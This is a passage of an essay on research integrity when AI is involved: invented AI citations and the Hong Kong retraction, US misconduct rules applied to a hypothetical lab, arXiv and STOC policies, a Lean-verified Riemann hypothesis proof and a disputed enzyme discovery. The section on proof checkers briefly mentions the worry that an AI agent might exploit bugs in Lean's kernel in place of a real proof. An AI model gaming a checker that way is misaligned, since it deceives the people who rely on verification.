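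The problem extends beyond AI research. Medical Dialogues' *AI Hallucinations and Fake Citations Threaten Trust in Biomedical Research* reports that about one biomedical paper in 2,800 contained fabricated references in 2023, and about one in 458 in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of one in 277 papers indexed in the PubMed database. These rates are lower than the one at NeurIPS, but the methods differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which field is more careful. Most of the affected biomedical papers had only one or two fabricated references. Review articles had them more often than other papers, which matters for the misconduct rules.

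### A retraction in Hong Kong

"Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong", a paper from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), appeared in *China Population and Development Studies* on 17 October 2025. Its first author was a doctoral student, and its corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean. At least 20 of its 61 references seemed not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The authors explained publicly how the references went wrong.

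Yip apologised for both himself and the student. According to Engineering Review, he said that the student had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them, and that he himself learned of the problem only when allegations circulated online. He might have noticed it earlier by reading the bibliography, since The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports that one of the untraceable papers listed him as a co-author.

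The first notice about the paper said that the errors did not affect its data or main conclusions. In December the journal retracted the paper anyway, at Yip's request. The retraction note admitted that the editorial office had neglected to check the references, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*.

HKU announced the result of its investigation the same week. It found that the paper cited non-existent publications generated by AI, and that the student had not disclosed this. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of his faculty and the university, while the student faced disciplinary procedures. The university's statement, as RTHK quotes it, does not use the term "research misconduct".

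In May 2026 an ethics journal retracted a paper arguing that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care. Its only author was a high school student. According to the retraction notice, the student used generative AI to find and interpret sources and did not check the references before submitting the paper. Retraction Watch also reports that peer review was manipulated, so the references may not have been the only reason for the retraction.

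### What the US rule forbids

Neither retraction required anybody to decide whether the author had committed misconduct, because a journal can retract an unreliable paper whatever the author's state of mind. A finding of misconduct is a judgement about a person. In the United States, Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs such findings for biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and the revision applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. Universities normally investigate their own researchers, and HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees those investigations.

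Research misconduct under the rule means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

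The current text, in eCFR's *Title 42*, requires three things for a finding:

1. The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. A preponderance of the evidence proves the allegation, which means that it is more likely true than not.

The institution or HHS has the burden of proving misconduct. The accused researcher has to prove any affirmative defence, but whoever decides the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. It is evidence of misconduct if a researcher deliberately destroys the relevant research records after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. An author who kept an AI agent's logs would therefore be unwise to delete them after learning of a complaint.

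Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after most commenters called it unnecessary. Committees can instead use ORI's *Honest Error* (2025), which recommends looking at whether the mistake was isolated or part of a pattern, whether it is scientifically plausible, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. If there are many errors, the committee could also check whether most of them changed the data to fit the hypothesis. References invented by an AI might look suspicious on this test even if the author was innocent, because a model asked for a source that supports a claim tends to invent one that does.

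The rule calls the accused the respondent. Before the revision, it defined the respondent as "the person" facing an allegation (ChanRobles, *§ 93.225 Respondent*), and its definition of "person" includes corporations. The revised version says "the individual" (CustomsMobile, *§ 93.237 Respondent*). An AI system could not have been a respondent under either version, but the new wording seems to exclude companies too.

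### Is an invented reference fabricated data?

The definition of fabrication covers data and results but does not mention references. In May 2026, staff at NIH and ORI interpreted it fairly strictly, saying that presenting non-existent, AI-generated references as real "could constitute data fabrication" (NIH, 2026).

ORI's guidance on generative AI followed on 14 August and drew a finer distinction. As Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* summarises it, an invented citation may fall outside the definition when references are not part of the data or results. It could count as fabrication in a literature review, where the references are part of what the researchers studied. Suppose an experimental paper cites a nonexistent article to support the background claim that asthma is common. The researchers have misled readers about the support for that claim, but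 they have not made up any data. If a review counts the same article among its forty trials, it reports a false result.

This reading is sensible, but it oddly means that the 20 missing references in the Hong Kong paper would count as fabrication only if somebody could show that they served as data. The number of missing references would make no difference. One could argue for a broader reading, since a sentence such as "Lee found that the drug halved mortality" reports a made-up result even if Lee is invented too. But committees that follow ORI's guidance would probably first ask what purpose the reference served in the paper.

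The federal definition of plagiarism also fits AI awkwardly, because it covers taking "another person's" words and an AI system is not a person. An author who passes off a chatbot's paragraph as their own would be plagiarizing under this definition only if the paragraph contained some person's work without credit. The author may still be breaking a journal's disclosure rule, and ICMJE says doing so can amount to misconduct in some circumstances.

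The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research in most non-medical fields, words its policy differently. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote it as covering misconduct that a researcher commits personally or with the help of other people, organisations or tools, explicitly including AI-based tools. HHS defines fabrication as making up data and recording or reporting them, so an author could argue that the AI made up the data and they only reported them. The NSF wording rules out this defence. NIH evidently doesn't accept it either, because it warns that researchers who use AI recklessly may commit misconduct, and it points readers to the NSF wording. But the HHS definition would be clearer if it explicitly ruled out this defence.

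HHS lets universities apply their own standards, so they can also punish conduct that the federal rule does not cover. Ohio State refers invented AI citations in academic work or courses to its committee on academic misconduct. A student there could face discipline for the asthma reference even if ORI did not pursue it.

### Knowing about the risk

The new version of the rule defines the three levels of fault that the old version left undefined. A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware that they are carrying it out, and recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

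For invented references, recklessness is usually the level at issue, since few authors want a fake reference in their paper. ORI's *State of Mind* (2026) says a committee must show that the respondent proposed, performed, reviewed or reported the research, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and was indifferent to that risk. A departure from accepted practice isn't enough on its own. A failure to take enough care isn't enough either, unless the respondent knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances".

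This standard is demanding, and it differs from the one for moral blame, where ignorance is no excuse if you should have found out. A committee can infer what someone knew from emails, drafts, computer files and interviews. It also has to choose between levels of intent because, on ORI's account, someone who acted recklessly cannot also have acted knowingly or intentionally.

### One invented trial, three authors

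Suppose the laboratory in the wrong-dose case has an NIH grant. This time its AI agent copies all forty doses correctly but adds a forty-first trial that nobody ran, with a reference, a dose and a result. The paper includes this trial in its pooled figures, and a reader who cannot find the trial reports the problem to the university.

The paper is a review, so the invented trial is part of its data, and the university could reasonably treat it as fabrication. Including a trial that nobody has looked up is also a significant departure from how researchers are supposed to conduct reviews. Proving that the trial doesn't exist should be straightforward, since the university could search trial registries and write to the supposed authors. It wouldn't need an AI detector, and ORI says its AI guidance covers proving misconduct with evidence beyond detectors alone. The university would still have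 to establish what each person knew.

First, suppose the postdoctoral researcher did not check the references and did not know that the agent could invent them. He had used it for two months without seeing it invent one. Under ORI's test he was careless but not reckless, so there would probably be no finding against him. The committee need not take his word for it, and might conclude that he did know if the agent displayed a warning every time he opened it or if he had attended a course on AI errors. By late 2026 it is difficult for a researcher to claim never to have heard that chatbots invent references. Still, he might honestly have thought that an agent searching a database of trials was safer than a chatbot writing from memory, and ORI's test concerns the particular circumstances.

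Now suppose he did know that the agent invents references. He had read in the developer's manual that 2% of its references do not exist, and he had deleted an invented trial from an earlier draft. If each of the forty-one references has an independent 2% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.98⁴¹, or about 56%. Because he knew of the risk and submitted the paper without looking up any of the references, he probably acted recklessly and therefore committed misconduct. If he had searched for the forty-first trial, failed to find it and left it in, he would have acted knowingly.

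Knowing the error rate would not count against him if he had acted on it. If he had looked up every reference but confused the invented trial with a real one of almost the same name, that would be an honest error. A partial check is harder to judge. If he had looked up ten references and found them all genuine, there would still be about a 47% chance that at least one of the other thirty-one was invented. A committee might find that check inadequate, but it would struggle to show that he was indifferent to the risk.

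The paediatrician read the draft to see whether it made clinical sense. She asked whether somebody had checked the references, and the postdoctoral researcher said yes. Even if he faced a misconduct finding, she probably would not, because she had no reason to know that his answer was false. Her position would be worse if she had signed knowing that the agent invented trials and that nobody had looked these up. The federal rule does not make her a party to his misconduct just because she is on the byline, but she still has to help correct the paper.

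### Sharing responsibility among co-authors

The rule lets a university add respondents as it learns more. The university does not have to open a separate inquiry for each new respondent, but it must notify them of the allegations and let them respond. HHS had proposed requiring institutions to consider whether additional researchers were responsible, and had listed the kinds of researcher to consider. After objections that this could harm innocent people, HHS left the matter to institutions' judgement. ORI's *Respondents* (2026) gives further guidance on cases with more than one respondent.

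The head of the laboratory is the hardest person to classify under the rules. If she told her staff to use the agent and never asked anybody to check it, she failed in her operational responsibility. Several commenters on the proposed rule asked for examples distinguishing careless from reckless supervision. HHS responded by making the definition of recklessness more specific to research, but ORI's guidance on state of mind contains no such examples. Under that definition, a supervisor who knew that the agent invented trials and still set up no checks would seem to be reckless, but one who never thought about the risk would not be.

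Yip said he did not know that his student had used AI to prepare the references. If so, a finding of recklessness would be unlikely under ORI's test. He still lost his administrative posts. That is defensible, since a university can reasonably expect an associate dean to supervise well, and removing him from a post is not a finding that he fabricated anything. But it means a senior author can face serious consequences for something that would not count as misconduct under the US rule.

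An earlier case at the journal *Environment and Planning E* shows that a careful author can also publish incorrect references. *Errors were generated* (2024) gives the editor's account. The original manuscript had correct references, but one of the authors later introduced errors by using ChatGPT without the submitting author's knowledge. The editor concluded that none of the incorrect references were fabricated. The submitting author could have checked every reference before the first submission and still published the wrong ones, so someone has to check the final version after the last edit.

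### Bans and revocations

Preprint servers and conferences can act much faster than a misconduct committee. In May 2026 arXiv, where most physicists and computer scientists post their papers before peer review, clarified its penalty for authors who do not check AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the authors' papers before they can post them on arXiv. He reasoned that if authors have clearly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

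The ban requires what Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Invented references count, and so do comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Particle.news reports that a moderator must document the problem, the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. Some entries in GPTZero's list, such as the real paper with one wrong author, would presumably not meet this threshold.

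arXiv asks a different question from ORI. It holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and evidence that they did not check is enough for a ban. All three authors in the example could presumably lose a year, including the paediatrician who was told that the references were fine. This is close to the view that every author must answer for the whole paper, which Levy thinks many human authors cannot do. It is easier to accept for a ban than for a misconduct finding, because arXiv is deciding whose papers it will post and doesn't have to establish that anybody was dishonest. But the ban could do lasting damage to a student who needs to post work before applying for jobs.

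Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Enforcement will probably also be uneven, because an author who leaves "Firstname Lastname" in the bibliography is easier to catch than one who replaces the placeholders with believable names.

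Conferences can reject a paper for invented references or revoke its acceptance, but an author can still submit other papers. Nature reports that publishers are exploring tools to catch invented citations before publication but have not settled what to do about those already in print. A correction seems adequate for one invented reference in an introduction, while a paper with twenty seems to warrant retraction.

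Funders have stronger powers. Ohio State quotes NIH as warning that if NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) and meanwhile disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. This warning covers more than invented references, because NIH does not consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

### Does leniency reward carelessness?

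*AI in research* (2026), from the publisher Frontiers, calls for an end to treating every AI-related issue as misconduct, on the grounds that researchers now use AI routinely while the limits of acceptable use are unclear. There is a good case for this. Bibliographies were full of errors before AI, as the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told *Nature*, and nobody proposed investigating every error. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so it should require more than a mistake. Harsh treatment might also lead authors to hide their use of AI, which would make errors harder to trace. NIH similarly says it does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices.

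The counterargument is that authors save time by not checking references, and some will take the chance if the worst that can happen is a correction. ORI's test for recklessness makes this worse in one respect, because it depends on what the author knew. A researcher who learns from a tool's manual that 2% of its references are invented is at greater risk of being found reckless than a colleague who never reads the manual. A rule about research integrity should not benefit researchers who know less about their tools.

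Universities can largely remove that advantage through training. After the Hong Kong case, HKU promised stronger mandatory training and assessment in using AI for all its researchers. Someone who has passed a test on invented references can hardly claim later that they did not know about them. At least under the US rule, such training would make many cases that now count as careless count as reckless, and it would give researchers fair warning first.

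I would not expect even good training to solve the problem alone, since misconduct proceedings are slow and start only after somebody complains.

The inquiry stage alone can take 90 days. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* suggests that generative AI may make unintentional fabrication more common, and questions whether a system that responds after the event is still appropriate. Prevention is unusually practical for references, because a journal could run a checking program on every submission and ask the authors to produce any source the program could not find. Robert Davison, a journal editor who commented on the Hong Kong case in The Star, also thought that enforcement ultimately depends on editors verifying reference lists.

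The two positions are also less opposed than they sound. A conference can revoke a paper for its fake references without accusing anyone of fabrication. Revocation takes away most of what a careless author hoped to gain, and it leaves misconduct findings for people who knew of the risk and ignored it.

### Developers

None of these rules gives the developer of an AI system a duty to prevent invented references. Journals, conferences and arXiv have little power over a company that submits no papers to them. The HHS rule requires a respondent to be an individual, so a university could not bring a case against the company that sold the agent. A developer that applied for a Public Health Service grant would count as an institution and would have to deal with allegations against its own staff, but only about research that the rule covers. NSF's wording about tools covers researchers who commit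 misconduct through an AI system, but does not make the developer answerable. Whether a developer might owe somebody money is a separate question, as it is when a client has paid for a report with invented references.

Developers can still affect how these cases turn out. In the example, the strongest evidence against the postdoctoral researcher was the 2% error rate stated in the manual. If the developer had measured that rate but not disclosed it, the researcher would have had a better defence, and the university would have had no misconduct case against the developer.

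## Results announced by AI companies: the Riemann hypothesis and a new enzyme system

When a laboratory buys an AI research agent, the developer usually never sees the resulting papers. An AI company that does research with its own model is both developer and operator. It chose the model's training data, runs the model, keeps the logs, and benefits if the result makes headlines. Sakana AI had both roles with The AI Scientist, although the papers it sent to a workshop were minor and it withdrew them.

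Two much bigger results came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company announced a new enzyme system in September 2026, and one of its mathematicians released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. The origin of the enzyme finding is disputed, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

### A proof without a paper

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x times the logarithm of x, which is close to the best possible bound.

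On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note and an archive of code on his website. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check each step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Alpöge also had a version in ordinary language, which he did not publish. It ran to more than 250,000 pages and he dismissed it as "slop", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

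A Lean archive has no byline, so Alpöge's note is the main record of who did what. Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The argument is based on a method that Stepanov used to prove an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Roughly, suppose a curve has N points and a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times over at each of them. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so N × m ≤ d, and a higher multiplicity m puts a tighter limit on N.

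The difficulty is finding anything like multiplicity among the whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and that he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. He says the toy setting led "us" to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function to a different group of symmetries. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. He credits Claude with proposing the length of the chain, √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X (a thousand lifts for primes up to a million), and adds that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier goes further than Alpöge's wording by crediting Claude with the idea of the chain as well as its length.

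The roles of other contributors are less clear. The note's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result that Mowshowitz says OpenAI announced that day, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge also thanks seventeen people by name without saying what each did, and promises to do this properly in a later write-up.

Mowshowitz's title names Claude first. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. The note supports Marcus on the guidance, but it cannot show what Claude would have done with a less able mathematician. The note is also an imperfect record because Claude supplied the timeline, and Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he is only paraphrasing Claude's summary, which might make no sense.

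### What the Lean organisations confirmed

The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) has the endorsement of two organisations that support the software, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. It applies four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared:

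1. The formal statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built the archive without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
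4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The communities congratulated Alpöge without mentioning Claude, and they certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, which help describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. For that version, readers can consult checks by individual mathematicians such as Rubinstein, who compiled every file and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

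### Trusting the checkers instead of the author

Readers of an ordinary proof rely partly on the author. Referees rarely check every line of a long argument, and they trust a respected number theorist more than a stranger. With a Lean proof, readers don't need the author's assurance that the argument is correct. Alpöge wrote that he believed he had a proof, and by the next evening readers could rely on the Lean proof instead of his word.

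This also removes one worry about a developer acting as operator. Maier points out that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge called the cynical interpretation of that timing false. The proof's correctness does not depend on who is right, because a commercial motive cannot make the kernel accept an invalid step.

Some of the outside checkers, including Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Sutherland's results are in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude Code only operated the checking programs, which produce the same result whoever starts them, so its use gives little reason to doubt that the checks were independent of Anthropic. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that others could repeat the run.

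Readers do have to trust the people who write the checkers. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one called con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) why the community wanted more checkers. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and researchers discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless someone asked it to. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in five others as well, and con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

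Readers can check a proof without taking the author's word for anything, because everything that makes it valid is in the text. Little other research can be checked so completely from the text alone. In the wrong-dose case, a program could confirm that the laboratory had pooled its numbers correctly, but somebody would still have to check the trial report to confirm that a trial had given children 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

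### What a person still has to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to decide whether the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Some mistakes in such a statement would do little harm. If the statement had failed to exclude the trivial zeros, it would have been false and nobody could have proved it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a function with no zeros had been substituted unnoticed for the zeta function in Alpöge's archive, the kernel would have accepted a worthless theorem. The communities' third test guards against this kind of mistake.

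The statement itself also has human authors who can explain it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. The generalised theorems lack this protection because their three statements about L-functions were written for the release, according to *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's clause-by-clause reading. In two of them, a "less than" sign excludes genuine zeros whose real part is not 1/2, so each statement's truth depends on that symbol.

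A paper that accompanies a Lean proof needs a separate check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with both a written proof and Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond. The code can be right while the written argument is wrong, so a reader who saw "verified in Lean" on the first page could easily be misled. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but when somebody writes one, it will need the same check.

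### Can Alpöge answer for the proof?

Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who admits that he has not mastered large parts of it. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Conrad was not a neutral observer, because his former student Alessandro Masullo had a competing 940-page proof, written without AI, which another mathematician posted online the same day. But many mathematicians would agree with the principle, since authors have traditionally had to be able to defend what they publish.

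Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees with Conrad. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and argues that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. Calegari does not think Alpöge is claiming traditional intellectual credit. He compares finding the proof somewhat to finding a book in a library, which everyone can now try to read. When a reader complained that this made Alpöge sound passive, Calegari agreed and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

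Of the two proofs posted on 20 November, Alpöge's is correct, but he could not explain it. Masullo could presumably explain his, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Whether Alpöge could answer for his proof depends on what answering for it requires. Levy describes it as being able to stand behind a conclusion as the product of reliable methods, and Alpöge could do that on the first day because Lean is about as reliable as any method. He would fail Tursunbayeva's stricter test, which requires a person who can reconstruct and defend each claim. One of Calegari's commenters replied to Conrad that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that mathematicians accept. The comparison is limited, because many mathematicians wrote that proof in pieces and each presumably understood their own, whereas some pieces of Alpöge's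 proof were not understood by anyone when he released it.

I think Calegari is right about the release, because withholding a correct proof would have helped nobody, and Alpöge was open about what he did not understand. If he had presented the proof as his own ordinary paper, Conrad's complaint would have been fair.

Other people then began to supply the explanation. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with Claude and two other companies' models. It deduces the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. This is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which makes the proof easier to study.

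Lean also does not check where ideas came from. The kernel will accept a lemma whether Alpöge, Claude or a mathematician in 1969 thought of it, and no step requires a reference. An author has to say which earlier results a paper uses. Rubinstein, an outsider, has started doing this part of the author's job in a guide that lists the published results in the Lean code.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved a new result about the zeta function and had volunteered to write the paper. According to the company, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined how the findings related to prior work before Anthropic published them.

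### The Clay prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Posting code on a personal website presumably does not begin the two-year wait. If Alpöge's promised write-up appeared in a journal in 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest. Under the usual journal rules, the paper would list only human authors.

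Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, Forshaw reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). On 4 December the institute published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which treated the proof as historic but said it also needed rigorous human understanding, according to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026). Formal verification alone would not satisfy the rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

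This condition concerns mathematicians in general, so other people could meet it for Alpöge. Something similar happened after Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online. Other mathematicians spent years filling in the details, and the institute offered the prize to Perelman alone. But Perelman understood his argument and lectured on it.

Under its rules, the institute also pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it may mention those people in the citation or recommend including them in the award. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule and imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had laid the groundwork, since the institute could not give it to an AI. The rule could be awkward to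 apply to the Riemann proof, because it is unclear whom the institute would name as the author of an insight produced by a model. The first item on Alpöge's timeline came from OpenAI, which had been releasing hundreds of AI-generated proofs.

### STOC's rules for authors

A prize committee can wait years for people to understand one famous proof, but a conference has only a few months to review hundreds of papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to deal with this problem. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

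Authors may submit at most five papers. The conference makes every submission public with its authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

At most conferences a rejected paper stays private, so a researcher who submits ten papers without reading them risks only ten rejections. Under STOC's rules, colleagues can see who submitted a bad paper. The video tests whether at least one person on the byline can explain how the argument works, which neither a reviewer's report nor a Lean check covers. Alpöge could probably have made a good video about the toy setting and the chain of lifts, but he would have had trouble with much of the rest.

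A video is a fairly weak test of whether authors understand their paper. An AI system can write the script, and viewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma holds. One author who understands the paper can also cover for coauthors who do not. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a more demanding test that a group of theory faculty has proposed for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

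It is too early to say whether the rules work. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. Publicity evidently did not deter many people, although the number might have been higher without the rules. The rules do ensure that each paper has a named person who has publicly claimed to understand it and whom other researchers can question.

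### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen team

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The same amount of searching would take a single agent more than two years. In early October, nobody yet knew what the new system does.

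CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

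Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are true, the Copenhagen team's conversations did not reach the agents by either of the two most obvious routes. It would still be unclear how much people steered the search, because somebody chose the databases, wrote the instructions and decided which of the agents' findings deserved attention. Any of those choices could have drawn on ideas already circulating among biologists.

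The two groups may also have made the same discovery independently, as scientists often do, since both could search the same public databases. In that case, nobody plagiarised anything. The Copenhagen researchers don't have enough evidence to tell coincidence from copying. They can prove what they wrote to Claude and when, but they cannot see the agents' instructions, the search logs, the training data or the record of who opened which transcripts.

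### Who owes the account?

Mathematicians had a similar argument the same month. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related one, and that OpenAI denied it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces the pair's approach to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, was on the outsiders' side of the dispute. A Lean certificate could not help him because it shows that a proof is valid but cannot show when a company decided to look for one.

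Claude cannot settle the enzyme question either. An agent can report which databases it searched, if it kept a log, but a language model cannot reliably identify which training document an idea came from. The people who ran the agents can explain what instructions they gave and how they selected the results. Only Anthropic, as the developer, can explain what Claude was trained on and who could read its users' conversations. Anthropic is responsible for both explanations here, whereas at a university the scientists would be responsible for the first and a separate company for the second.

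The company also has an interest in the answer. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) complains that years of work by many researchers end in headlines about what AI discovered, and that this publicity benefits the companies. Journals' bans on AI authors tempt academics to understate what an AI system did, but a developer promoting its own model is tempted to understate the human contribution. This incentive is a reason to take Mestre's suspicion about human guidance seriously, although it is not evidence that he is right.

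Journals would have more influence over such a developer than over one that only sells a tool. If Anthropic's biologists submitted the enzyme work as a paper, they would be its human authors, and an editor could ask them for the logs and for a statement of which choices people made. No journal editor reviews an announcement on a company's website, so this information becomes public only if the company volunteers it.

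I think the duty to explain falls mainly on Anthropic, because it claimed the discovery and has the records. It could publish the agents' instructions and a list of when people intervened, and let an independent biologist compare the dated logs with the Copenhagen team's drafts. It need not prove that no influence was possible, which may be impossible to prove. Other users' privacy is a good reason not to release transcripts in general, but the Copenhagen researchers could consent to a search of the training data for their own conversations. Even if the finding turned out to be independent, Anthropic could acknowledge in any paper that the Copenhagen team had reached it too.

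## Stephen Thaler's attempts to name a machine as author and inventor

Claude's credit for the Riemann proof has no legal effect. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, wanted legally recognized credit for his AI systems. He asked the US Copyright Office to register one of them as the author of a picture, and he asked patent offices in several countries to accept one called DABUS as an inventor. Thaler himself, not the machines, would own the copyright and the patents.

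### A picture with a machine as its author

On the copyright application for the picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", Thaler listed "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the copyright claimant, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the law did not require it.

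That concession narrowed the case. In federal district court, Thaler added that he had instructed and directed the AI, which might have made him the author. The judge held that he had waived this argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. On appeal, he challenged that finding in a single sentence, which was too little to revive the argument. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) therefore holds only that a machine cannot be the sole author of a work under the Copyright Act of 1976. It does not decide whether Thaler was the author because he made and used the machine.

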